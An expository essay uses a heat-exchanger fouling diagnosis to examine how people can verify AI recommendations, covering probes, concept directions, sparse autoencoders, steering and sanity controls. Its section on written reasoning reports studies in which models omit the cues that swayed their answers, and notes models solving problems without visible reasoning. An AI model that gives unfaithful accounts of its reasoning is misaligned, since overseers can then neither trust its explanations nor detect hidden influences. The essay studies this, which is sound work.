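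The energy balance also holds. The oil now loses 10 × 2.0 × 22 = 440 kW, and the water gains 6 × 4.18 × 17.5, which is also about 440 kW. If each stream's inlet and outlet flow readings also match, there is no large leak.

Fouling should make the oil leave hotter and the water cooler, and both have happened. To check the size of the effect, the engineer can repeat the calculation. The temperature difference is now 72.5 degrees at one end and 68 at the other, which gives a log-mean difference of 70.2 K and

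$$U = \frac{440{,}000}{20 \times 70.2} \approx 313\ \text{W/m}^2\text{K}.$$

The heat flow has fallen by 27 per cent but $U$ has fallen by 34 per cent, because the streams are now further apart in temperature and this partly makes up for the dirt. The resistances of the wall, the deposits and the thin layer of fluid on each side add together, as the trade magazine Chemical Processing explains. If only the deposits have changed, their resistance is the difference between the two totals:

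$$R_f = \frac{1}{313} - \frac{1}{476} \approx 0.0011\ \text{m}^2\text{K/W}.$$

The engineer's result agrees with the software's. Her calculation is short because she treats the exchanger as one wall with one coefficient. *MEttLE*, a project on teaching estimation, recorded two experienced electrical engineers working in much the same way, building up a model of a problem until they had one simplified equation. Her result is weaker evidence if the software used the same thermometers, since a faulty one would cause errors in both results.

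She can also calculate how thick the deposits would have to be. If they conduct heat about as well as still water (0.6 W/m K), a resistance of 0.0011 corresponds to a layer about 0.7 mm thick, which is plausible, whereas 7 cm would be absurd. Inside a tube with a 21 mm bore, a 0.7 mm layer would raise the pressure drop by more than a third at the same flow, because pressure drop is roughly inversely proportional to the fifth power of the bore. Measuring the pressure drop is therefore a good further check. However, a layer that conducts heat badly enough could be too thin to show up on the pressure gauges, so a normal pressure drop wouldn't rule out deposits.

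Limiting cases are more useful for testing the software's model than for testing a single diagnosis. If the engineer can run the model on inputs of her choice, she can set the water flow close to zero. That little water could carry away almost no heat, so the oil should leave at nearly 120 °C. A model that still predicts 100 °C is unreliable there, even if it works well in the plant's normal range. She has to choose a case whose answer she already knows. As Hofmann and colleagues point out for a block sliding down a slope, substituting an arbitrary angle gives a number but nothing to compare it with. The 31 physicists they surveyed thought that checking limiting cases was harder for students than checking units.

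The engineer can also check how quickly the readings changed. Deposits usually take weeks or months to build up, so a gradual rise in the oil outlet temperature since spring would fit fouling, while a jump overnight would suggest a problem with a valve or an instrument. The rate isn't conclusive, though. Chemical Processing also warns that seemingly minor changes in operating conditions can dramatically change how fast an exchanger fouls.

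### Rival causes

Low water flow would also make the oil leave too hot. Suppose the wall is clean but the water flow has halved to 3 kg/s, and the oil leaves at 98 °C. The oil still gives up 440 kW, but half as much water absorbs it, so the water warms by 35 degrees and leaves at about 65 °C. That is hotter than it would leave a clean exchanger at full flow, whereas deposits would make it leave cooler than that. An explanation that reports only the oil's temperature therefore omits the water's outlet temperature, which an engineer needs to tell the two causes apart.

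| Case | Oil leaves at | Water leaves at | Heat lost by oil | Heat gained by water | $U$ (W/m² K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 °C | 53.9 °C | 600 kW | 600 kW | 476 |
| Fouled | 98 °C | 47.5 °C | 440 kW | 440 kW | 313 |
| Clean, water flow halved | 98 °C | 65.1 °C | 440 kW | 440 kW | 359 |
| Outlet readings of 98 and 53.9 °C at normal flows | 98 °C | 53.9 °C | 440 kW | 600 kW | Not reliable |

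$U$ also falls when water flow is low, because slow water carries heat away from the wall less readily. A fall in $U$ therefore does not prove that there are deposits. The Indian Bureau of Energy Efficiency's *Energy Performance Assessment of Heat Exchangers* begins by stating that any deviation from the design coefficient will indicate fouling, but one of its worked examples contradicts this. In a power station condenser, where cooling water turns exhaust steam back into liquid, the coefficient had dropped from 2.37 to 1.75 kW/m² K. The guide attributes the drop to gas that had mixed with the steam and could not condense. It advises operators to look for leaks and vent the gas, which cleaning the tubes would not have removed.

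In another of the guide's examples, an oil cooler, the higher pressure drop on the water side indicates fouling. In a unit that uses steam to vaporise chlorine, the suspected fault is a leaking tube, and the guide suggests testing the acidity of the condensed steam. Both measurements are useful because the rival causes would affect them differently.

### When the two sides disagree

Now suppose the oil outlet reads 98 °C but the water outlet still reads 53.9 °C, with 6 kg/s on its flow meter. The software prints this:

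> The oil leaves at 98 °C, 8 degrees hotter than when the wall was clean, although both flows and both inlet temperatures are unchanged. Deposits on the wall reduce heat transfer, which would cause this rise.

This explanation cites real quantities and a real mechanism, and every number in it matches the display. But according to the readings, the water gains 600 kW while the oil loses only 440 kW. Heat escaping through the shell can't explain the 160 kW difference, because it would make the water gain less heat than the oil loses. If the fluids are what the engineer thinks they are, at least one instrument must be wrong, and the diagnosis has no support until she knows which. Leaving out a discrepancy like this would make a good planted flaw, an error that researchers insert to see whether experts find it.

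The exchanger is clean if the oil thermometer is reading 8 degrees high, but fouled if the water thermometer is reading 6.4 degrees high. A faulty flow meter could also explain the mismatch. An oil flow of 13.6 kg/s instead of 10 would make the heat lost by the oil equal the heat gained by the water, and would give a $U$ of about 448, not far below the clean value. Before paying for a shutdown, the engineer can put a portable thermometer on the oil outlet. If it reads 90 °C, she should repair the old thermometer and leave the exchanger alone.

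A small mismatch is weaker evidence of a real disagreement because the measurements are uncertain. In *Assessing heat exchanger performance data using temperature measurement uncertainty*, Tatara and Lupia (2011) calculated an uncertainty of 11.6 per cent in the heat load of a sample water cooler. If the same uncertainty applied to both sides here, the oil would be losing between about 390 and 490 kW and the water gaining between 530 and 670 kW. These ranges do not overlap, so the disagreement is probably real. But if deposits had raised the oil outlet only to 92 °C, the heat flow would be 560 kW, which is too close to 600 kW to tell the difference.

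Errors grow when the engineer calculates the fouling resistance, because she subtracts two similar numbers. If the true $U$ is 450, slightly below its clean value, a measurement that is 10 per cent too high gives 495, and the deposits appear to have a negative resistance. Tatara and Lupia cite a study of nuclear power plants in which the error in the fouling factor exceeded 900 per cent in an extreme case, because the temperature differences were small and each point had only one sensor. Taking many readings from one sensor doesn't help if that sensor always reads high, so Tatara and Lupia recommend three or four sensors for each temperature. In their sample calculation, using three sensors instead of two cut one component of the uncertainty from 0.34 to 0.08 °C.

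According to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, the US nuclear regulator required utilities to demonstrate that safety-related heat exchangers perform their function, and the industry then wrote guidelines for the tests and their uncertainty. If a recommendation gives a fouling resistance of 0.0011, the engineer also needs the error range.

### Explanations as certificates

The heat balance is useful because it lets the engineer test the diagnosis without repeating all the work behind it. Fok and Weld (2023) develop this idea into a general theory in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation, and that most explanations do not make this possible.

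In one theory, a good explanation is like a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that makes a hard problem easy to check. Suppose someone asks whether three colours are enough to colour every point in a network so that no two linked points match. As far as anyone knows, finding a colouring can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. A highlighted path through a maze also makes a solution easy to check, and experiments with mazes supply some of the evidence for the theory.

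Fok and Weld tabulate 29 experimental results. In five, all from tasks that involved answering questions or solving mazes, they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Fok and Weld judge that the explanations in the other 24, mostly scores or highlights for important inputs, did not allow verification. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in only three of these, and in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

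The split is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, a trusted text can settle a trivia question, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. The table is therefore better evidence that some tasks suit verification than that adding a verifiable explanation would help with the others. Fok and Weld partly accept this, since they expect answers in most tasks to be hard to verify whatever the explanation.

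Even an AI that is usually wrong can help if a person can verify its answers. In a hypothetical example, a person is right 80 per cent of the time and an AI only 10 per cent, but the person can always tell from the AI's explanation whether its answer is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the rest alone, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82 per cent.

A failed check proves less than a successful one, because a recommendation can be correct even when its explanation is faulty. Fok and Weld call such a recommendation "right for the wrong reason" and warn that people may then reject good advice. An invalid path through a maze does not show that the maze has no exit, and the missing 160 kW does not show that the exchanger is clean. Even if a check confirms that the exchanger is dirty, cleaning it may not be worthwhile.

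Machine-checked mathematics comes closest to complete verification. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and it came with no human-readable paper (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). One independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians can be sure of the result without knowing how Claude found it or why it is true. People still had to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, one of four points that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean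 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Checkers can also have faults, so Lean now ships with several (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). No such program can certify that an exchanger is dirty, because that depends on the state of the plant as well as on logic.

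### The limits of verification

A forecaster who receives a warning of hail tomorrow cannot verify it today. She can check whether the air is as moist and unstable as stated in the explanation, and she can reject the warning if it relies on a faulty radar image. But even if every reason given is correct, the hail may not arrive. Fok and Weld recognise this problem and prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows whichever adviser is more likely to be right, even if that adviser turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, if a bank followed identical advice on two identical loan applications and only one borrower defaulted, its reliance would count as appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other.

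Checking also takes time. If $p$ is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal the error, and $L$ the loss that this would avoid, the check is worth doing when it costs less than

$$p \times d \times L.$$

Suppose 5 per cent of cleaning recommendations are wrong, the heat balance catches 60 per cent of those, and a needless clean costs €20,000. The check is then worth €600 on average, which easily justifies an hour of an engineer's time. A check can also reject good advice by mistake, which lowers its value a little. For a valve adjustment that would waste €500 if it were wrong, the same check is worth only €15. An engineer who receives dozens of minor recommendations a day will therefore accept most of them unchecked, which is reasonable.

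Like Peter Clark, who wants an explanation to show why a conclusion is valid, Fok and Weld hold that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. A faithful printout of the thousands of weights in a large linear model, for example, would not help the engineer. Their argument is persuasive for isolated decisions, but an engineer at a plant may use the same software for years, so few of her decisions are isolated. Suppose the model recommends cleaning an exchanger whenever six months have passed since its last recorded clean, and another program adds a heat balance afterwards as the explanation. The balance may be sound for the exchanger in front of her. But if a crew then cleans a different exchanger and forgets to record it, the model will still recommend cleaning it. A faithful explanation of the earlier recommendation would have warned her about this kind of mistake and shown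 the developer what to fix. Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations can help with debugging and can teach people what a system is good at over time.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, object to the theory from a different direction. They prove that an ideal reasoner who already has all the input data and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the software computed the explanation from those same things. If $R$ is the best average result that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

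$$R(\text{data, prediction, explanation}) = R(\text{data, prediction}).$$

An explanation can therefore help only because people overlook or misuse the information they have. It might help without verifying anything. For example, a note that the model has no data on the bypass valve can't establish whether the exchanger is dirty, but it may prompt the engineer to check the valve.

Their evidence that explanations can help without verification is less convincing than the proof. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Most of the gain evidently didn't depend on which words were highlighted. People may have become more willing to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were, which is the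 blind trust that worries Fok and Weld.

The theory needs to be somewhat weaker for an engineer. Explanations she can verify are the most likely to help her catch a wrong recommendation, but others may still point her to something she can check.

### Where physical intuition misleads

An engineer can check a recommendation against physics only as well as they understand the physics. People tend to assume that effects grow in proportion, which Hofmann and colleagues call the illusion of linearity. In their example, someone who doubles a detector's distance from a lamp might expect it to receive half the light, but it receives a quarter. An engineer could make the same mistake with the exchanger. Its first layer of deposits reduced the heat flow by 160 kW, from 600 to 440, but a second, identical layer would reduce it by only about 93 kW more. An engineer who expects to lose another 160 kW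 might reject sound advice to wait a few more months before cleaning.

In *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations*, experts were quick to question a simulated result that conflicted with their expectations, whereas novices seldom noticed a problem. One expert remarked that a result "is a bit exaggerated, is not it?" A surprised expert has good reason to check, but the mistake may be in either the result or her expectation.

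An explanation can also interfere with the engineer's own expectation. Fok and Weld review studies in which people who saw an explanation before forming their own view became anchored to it. They add that when an explanation conflicts with people's intuitions, people may find it easier to explain the conflict away than to investigate it. So an engineer can accept a familiar explanation, such as deposits, too readily, or dismiss an unfamiliar one, such as trapped gas, without checking it.

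Correct recommendations that look wrong are the hardest to judge. Research on human groups, which Fok and Weld draw on, suggests that a member with the right answer can persuade the others only if they know enough to recognise that it is right. An engineer who has never seen gas accumulate in a condenser may reject that diagnosis however well the software explains it. Her own list of possible causes won't help, because it omits the true one. Measuring the pressure drop on the steam side might help, because the gas raises it.

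A correct recommendation can look wrong even on familiar equipment. Suppose the software recommends cleaning an oil cooler that is dirty but still transferring 600 kW, the same as when clean, with the water leaving at its usual 53.9 °C. The heat transfer is normal only because the oil is arriving at 153 °C instead of 120 °C, and the larger temperature difference makes up for the fouling. The heat lost by the oil matches the heat gained by the water, so the readings give no sign of an instrument fault. An engineer who checked only the heat transfer and the water temperature could conclude that the software was wrong. She can detect the fouling by calculating $U$, which comes to 313, below its clean value.

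## Tests of whether the model uses the physical quantities it names

By calculating $U$, the engineer finds out whether an exchanger is dirty. She doesn't find out whether the software used $U$, or anything like it, to reach its recommendation. Suppose a neural network reduces a week of readings from a crude exchanger to two internal numbers. One, $h_1$, measures how far $U$ has fallen below its clean value. The other, $h_2$, measures how much heavier the crude is than usual. On both scales 0 is normal and 1 is a large difference. The network recommends cleaning when the score

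$$s = 2h_2 - 1$$

is above zero, so it ignores $h_1$ altogether. In the plant's records, exchangers were usually dirty when the refinery was processing heavy crude, so the network was usually right. A separate program explains each recommendation by reporting the fall in $U$, which is good physics but doesn't describe the model.

Then the refinery changes supplier. If heavy crude arrives just after a cleaning, $h_1$ is 0, $h_2$ is 1, and the software recommends cleaning an exchanger that is already clean. The engineer can catch this by calculating $U$. But if the exchanger fouls while the crude is normal, the score is −1 and the software recommends nothing, so the engineer has no recommendation to check.

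### Probes and concept directions

The numbers that a network computes between its input and its output are called activations. A linear probe tests whether they contain a particular quantity. A researcher runs the model on many cases in which $U$ is known, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and fits a weighted sum:

$$\hat{U} = w \cdot h + b.$$

If the sum predicts $U$ well in new cases, that layer contains information about $U$. In the refinery example, the probe would succeed because $h_1$ is present in the layer, even though the score doesn't depend on it. A successful probe therefore shows only that a quantity is available to the rest of the model.

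Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method called TCAV that also takes the output into account. To test whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, they collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record the activations for both. They fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction $v$ at right angles to its boundary is the concept direction, which points from "not striped" towards "striped". They then calculate how much the zebra score $s$ would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

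$$S = \nabla s(h) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive. Even a random set of pictures gives some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

In the refinery example, the gradient of the score is $(0, 2)$, because only $h_2$ affects it. If the fouled and clean examples contain the same mix of crudes, the direction for fouling is $(1, 0)$ and $S$ is 0, which is correct. If the fouled examples come mostly from months of heavy crude, the direction may tilt to $(0.8, 0.6)$. Then $S$ is 1.2 in every case, the TCAV score is 100 per cent, and the method wrongly indicates that the model uses fouling. Repeating the procedure with new random examples wouldn't help, because the fouled examples would tilt the direction the same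 way each time. Kim and colleagues show how a concept direction reflects whatever its examples have in common. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

### Sparse autoencoders and interventions

An intervention is a more direct test. The researcher changes a number inside the model, lets the calculation finish, and compares the new output with the original. When the crude is heavy and the exchanger is dirty, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 1 and the score is 1. Setting $h_1$ to 0 leaves the score at 1, while setting $h_2$ to 0 lowers it to −1. This applies Woodward's idea of explanation to the model instead of the plant.

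Real networks are harder to edit, because one activation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to split a model's internal activity into many separate features, few of them active at once. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained one on GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast describes each of 40,962 points on the globe with 512 activations, $v$. The autoencoder converts these to features $\alpha$ and back again:

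$$\alpha = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\alpha + b.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the 512 activations into 4,096 candidate features. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the others to zero, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ rebuilds the activations from those 32. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset $b$ until $\hat{v}$ is close to $v$. Training uses no labels, so a person has to name each feature afterwards by looking at where and when it is active.

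Each feature $f$ has its own column $w_f$ in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the activations. MacMillan and Ouellette's method of raising or lowering a feature by a fraction $\gamma$ amounts to

$$v' = v + \gamma\,\alpha_f\,w_f.$$

A $\gamma$ of 0.1 raises the feature by a tenth, and −1 would remove it. The part of $v$ that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct stays unchanged, so reconstruction errors don't affect the forecast.

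### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

The autoencoder learned from 40 years of weather data, sampled every six hours. To find features for tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette tested how well each feature alone predicted cyclones that people had marked on maps. They scored each feature with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a detector misses cyclones or raises false alarms. The best feature scored 0.48, and the best single activation scored 0.01. A score of 0.48 is far from perfect, but a high score was hard to reach because points without a cyclone outnumbered points with one by about 10,000 to 1.

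A feature that is active around hurricanes might only be detecting strong rotation at certain latitudes. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore changed the feature during forecasts of Hurricane Ida that started on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to intensify rapidly. They raised or lowered it by 5, 10 or 50 per cent at every step of a ten-day forecast. Raising it strengthened the forecast hurricane and lowering it weakened it, with larger changes having larger effects. The storm roughly kept its path and died out over land, except with the 50 per cent increase, which produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

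They also checked the altered forecasts against physics, much as the engineer does with a heat balance. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward push of the pressure roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v_\theta^2}{r} + f v_\theta.$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of equal pressure, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v_\theta$ the speed of the wind around it, and $f$ the effect of the Earth's rotation. MacMillan and Ouellette calculated the wind from the pressure and compared it with the forecast wind. The calculated and forecast winds agreed well for moderate changes to the feature, so the model had strengthened the wind and the pressure difference together.

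This is good evidence that the feature affects the intensity of forecast storms, but weaker evidence of what the feature represents. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the later layers may correct a disturbed forecast, in which case the balance would reflect those layers more than the feature. Two other features followed the seasonal extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from the weather, but they report only a correlation.

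### Steering a simulated flow

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, intervened without an autoencoder. They used Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained to predict many kinds of physical simulation, including fluids and exploding stars. They took simulations of fluid layers sliding past each other, some with vortices and some with smooth flow, and averaged the activations in each group. The difference between the averages gave a direction for "vortex":

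$$\Delta = \bar{a}_{\text{vortex}} - \bar{a}_{\text{smooth}}, \qquad a' = a + \lambda\Delta.$$

Fear and colleagues added this direction to the activations $a$ during new predictions, with strength $\lambda$, and rescaled the result to the activations' original size. Subtracting the direction removed vortices from the predicted flow. Walrus predicts how the flow changes at each step, so the subtraction might merely have set those changes to zero, leaving the flow in its smooth starting state. They therefore added the direction to flows that would otherwise have stayed smooth, and vortices appeared. In the same way, they found directions that blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids, and others that made a vortex form earlier or later.

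Fear and colleagues also tested the vortex direction on other systems. In a simulation of colliding gases, it produced more rotation, especially along shock fronts, where vortices are expected. In a chemical reaction with no flowing fluid, it turned drifting spots into spirals. They suggest that Walrus learned an abstract concept of rotation. If so, "vorticity" is too narrow a name for it, and an explanation of the chemical reaction that used the name would be false.

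It is also unclear whether the altered flows are physically possible. When Fear and colleagues subtracted the full direction, which has a separate value for each position, the pressure pattern inverted, although less rotation should have flattened it. Averaging the direction over all positions removed this problem but produced smaller, less well-formed vortices. Flows far from forming a vortex needed such a strong intervention that their pressure and velocity became completely distorted. Fear and colleagues could not say whether Walrus simulates a real disturbance, follows altered but consistent physics, or just makes the output look more like a vortex.

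A similar intervention may not affect the model's output. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports control over a video model's internal representation of whether a scene is physically plausible, but leaves generating video from the altered representation to future work.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, had less success with Walrus. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features on a middle layer and looked for features that followed enstrophy, which measures the total rotation in a flow. The best feature had a rank correlation with enstrophy of 0.85. When they shuffled the order of the enstrophy values to see what chance would produce, 99 per cent of the correlations were below 0.30. With the values in their original order, about 10 per cent of the features (more than 2,000) passed this threshold,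 too many to single out the ones that matter. The threshold was probably too low, since any two quantities that drift steadily during a simulation will correlate, and shuffling removes the drift.

Some features looked meaningful at first because they were active in the same bands of fluid early in two simulations with different viscosity. Later in the simulations, their activity no longer matched, even for vortices of similar shape. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't tell whether the problem comes from Walrus, the autoencoder or their choice of a single layer, and they advise caution about claims that such models have learned physics.

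### Three checks on a neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) sets out stricter rules for naming a feature. It studies PolarBERT, which estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in 256 numbers, and a smaller network called the direction head converts these into a direction. The direction head receives no other input, so information about the event cannot bypass an edit to the summary.

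The team trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on these summaries and applied three checks, each on events kept apart for the purpose:

1. **Association.** The feature must tell events with the property from events without it, both in the events used to find the feature and in new ones.
2. **Selectivity.** It must still do so when the two groups are matched on other properties, such as total light and the neutrino's true direction.
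3. **Causal relevance.** Removing the feature, or writing in its value from another kind of event, must change the output by more than the same edit to comparable features does.

In the refinery example, the selectivity check would have revealed the tilt in the fouling direction by comparing fouled and clean exchangers processing similar crude.

The strongest feature responded to bright events with little noise, and distinguished them from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). After matching, the AUROC was still 0.79. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then removed this feature, and whole families of similar ones, and measured the effect on the direction head. They also trained a second head on the same summaries to predict the size of the direction error.

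| Features removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 194 features that favour clean events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 features that favour noisy events | −0.01° | −0.085 |

For comparison, replacing the entire summary with an average one moved the predicted direction by 56 degrees. The direction head therefore makes almost no use of these features, although one of the four autoencoders gave a different result for the clean family. The uncertainty head does use them, since removing the bright-event feature alone raised its predicted error by about a third.

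An explanation such as "this event is bright and clean" could therefore be faithful for one output of a model and unfaithful for another, even though both outputs use the same summary. In a plant, a test showing that the software uses $U$ to diagnose fouling would not show that it uses $U$ to schedule the cleaning.

Removing a feature can wrongly suggest that the model uses the quantity the feature tracks. One feature's average activity rose with the total light, but the feature failed the selectivity check. Removing it increased the direction error by 15 degrees for bright events. Raising it above its normal value also increased the error. If the direction head were using the feature to measure brightness, there would be no obvious reason for the error to be smallest at exactly the feature's normal value. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the feature helps keep the whole summary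 in a usable form.

They also looked for what the direction head does use. Its output was most sensitive to one direction in the summary, which matched none of the physical quantities they tested. A faithful explanation of the neutrino's estimated direction would have to mention this unnamed quantity, which would make the explanation hard for a physicist to use or check.

### Controls that should fail

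A model that has learned nothing should fail a test of whether it has learned physics. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this idea to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on copies with random weights. Another language model then described each feature the autoencoders found and tried to predict from the description where the feature would be active. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

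Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead, fixing some of its parts at or near random values and training the rest. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried found only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, although their reconstructions accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations.

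In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) applied such controls in physics. The Particle Transformer classifies jets, which are narrow sprays of particles produced by collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. It assigns each simulated jet to one of ten types and is right 74.6 per cent of the time. Neeraj and Sarkar trained autoencoders on its activations and, as controls, on those of an untrained copy of the network and on the real activations with each one shuffled separately across particles. The shuffling destroyed the relations between activations.

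The standard measures of autoencoder quality did not separate the trained model from the controls. The autoencoders left between 0.6 and 6.5 per cent of the variation unexplained in the trained model, and between 0.6 and 3.7 per cent in the untrained copy. A good autoencoder should also find the same features when retrained from a different random start. In the trained model, 1 to 9 per cent of features reappeared, compared with up to 32 per cent in the shuffled data.

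Neeraj and Sarkar then required each feature to affect the output, match a known physical quantity and reappear in another autoencoder. Of 12,211 features in the later of the two layers they examined, 917 passed the test for an effect on the output, 259 of those also matched a known quantity, and 37 of those reappeared. In 16 cases, the autoencoder's features also reappeared more often overall than those of both controls. None remained after a correction for the thousands of tests.

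The choice of control greatly affected the results. Neeraj and Sarkar had first compared each feature's effect with the effects of random directions. By chance, 5 per cent of ordinary features should pass this test, but between 9 and 63 per cent did, probably because most random directions hardly affect the network's output. They would have certified 58 features with this test, many of them apparently for jet mass.

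Larger groups of features gave better evidence. In the same layer, 7.5 per cent of the trained model's features passed the stricter test of effect, against less than 0.4 per cent in either control. Removing all the features that matched jet mass lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points, whereas removing random groups of equal strength lowered it by less than 2. Neeraj and Sarkar also erased every linear trace of the known physical quantities from the model's summary of each jet. Accuracy fell from 74.6 to 41.3 per cent, while random erasures of the same size lowered it only to 69.9. The model clearly uses known physics, although no single feature could be confirmed as the place where this happens.

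Even then, the internal quantity may not be quite the one that physicists mean. Neeraj and Sarkar tested this with a limiting-case check like the engineer's. They split a particle into two that travel in exactly the same direction, which barely changes the mass of a jet, and used a linear probe to read the mass from the model's activations. The probe's value moved several hundred times as far as the true mass did, and about as far as the particle count moves when one particle is added. The model's version of mass therefore also depends on the number of particles, which simulations reproduce less reliably than mass.

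Neeraj and Sarkar also found that the model uses information its description seems to rule out. The model is supposed to receive only the motion of the particles, but the simulation had included each particle's mass when calculating its energy. Setting all these masses to zero reduced accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, though part of that loss may come from giving the model unfamiliar inputs. Still, an explanation in terms of jet shape would have left out something the model depends on, and real detector data may not supply that information in the same form.

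### What the controls imply for earlier claims

Looking interpretable or matching a known concept is no longer enough to show that a feature means something. Using satellite data, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) found in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that their features each matched few kinds of land cover, as features with a single meaning should, but so did the features of an autoencoder with a fixed random dictionary. Only the accuracy of the reconstruction depended on learning the dictionary.

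The sea-ice features in GraphCast now look doubtful, because MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on an untrained GraphCast and its features also varied with the seasons and mostly responded to particular regions. A feature that responds to the Arctic and has a yearly cycle will follow the ice whether or not the model has learned anything about ice. The cyclone feature is more convincing, because it follows individual storms and altering it changes their strength in the forecast. To test how distinctive it is, one could make equally large changes to other active features and train a second autoencoder from a different initialization. The vortex direction in Walrus doesn't depend on an autoencoder, so these results don't count against it directly, but it needs to be compared with other directions that affect the output as strongly.

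Autoencoders can still be useful despite these control results. Heap and colleagues found that features in the deeper layers of trained language models were less tied to single words than those in random copies, a difference the usual scores did not reflect. They also cite research on chess where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Physical data may resemble chess more than language, which is a reason to run the controls in each field rather than assume the result.

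### Written reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a plant might show this text to the engineer as the rationale. To test whether the text is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a professor prefers B. If the hint changes the answer to B, they check whether the written reasoning includes the hint as a reason.

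Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models trained to reason at length describe the cues that influence their answers more often than ordinary models do. When a cue had influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59 per cent of the time, and the comparable model without reasoning training did so 7 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still omitted the cue's influence in about two cases in five.

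At the refinery, the cue might be a line in the shift log that reads "supervisor thinks E-104 is fouled". If adding the line changes the diagnosis to fouling, and the rationale mentions only temperatures, the rationale omits a cause of the diagnosis, even if the temperatures are all correct. An engineer who treats the software as a second opinion would be hearing the supervisor's opinion again. The plant could run this test itself, without access to the model's internals, by removing one line at a time from the log.

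The hint test covers only one kind of unfaithfulness, as Chua and Evans point out. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews other tests, including one in which researchers cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, it probably didn't depend on that step. The review also cites evidence that a model's private reasoning may be more faithful than the text it shows to users, and an engineer is more likely to see the text shown to users. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so there is sometimes no text to test.

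### Faithful explanations of wrong advice

Suppose the refinery replaces its network with one whose score is $2h_1 - 1$, which does use the fall in $U$. A probe finds $h_1$, the concept direction has a positive effect, and removing $h_1$ changes the recommendation, so the new software passes every test. Its explanation is also faithful. If the thermometer on the hot outlet then reads too high, the calculated $U$ falls. The software recommends cleaning an exchanger that is already clean, and its explanation correctly gives the fall in calculated $U$ as the reason.

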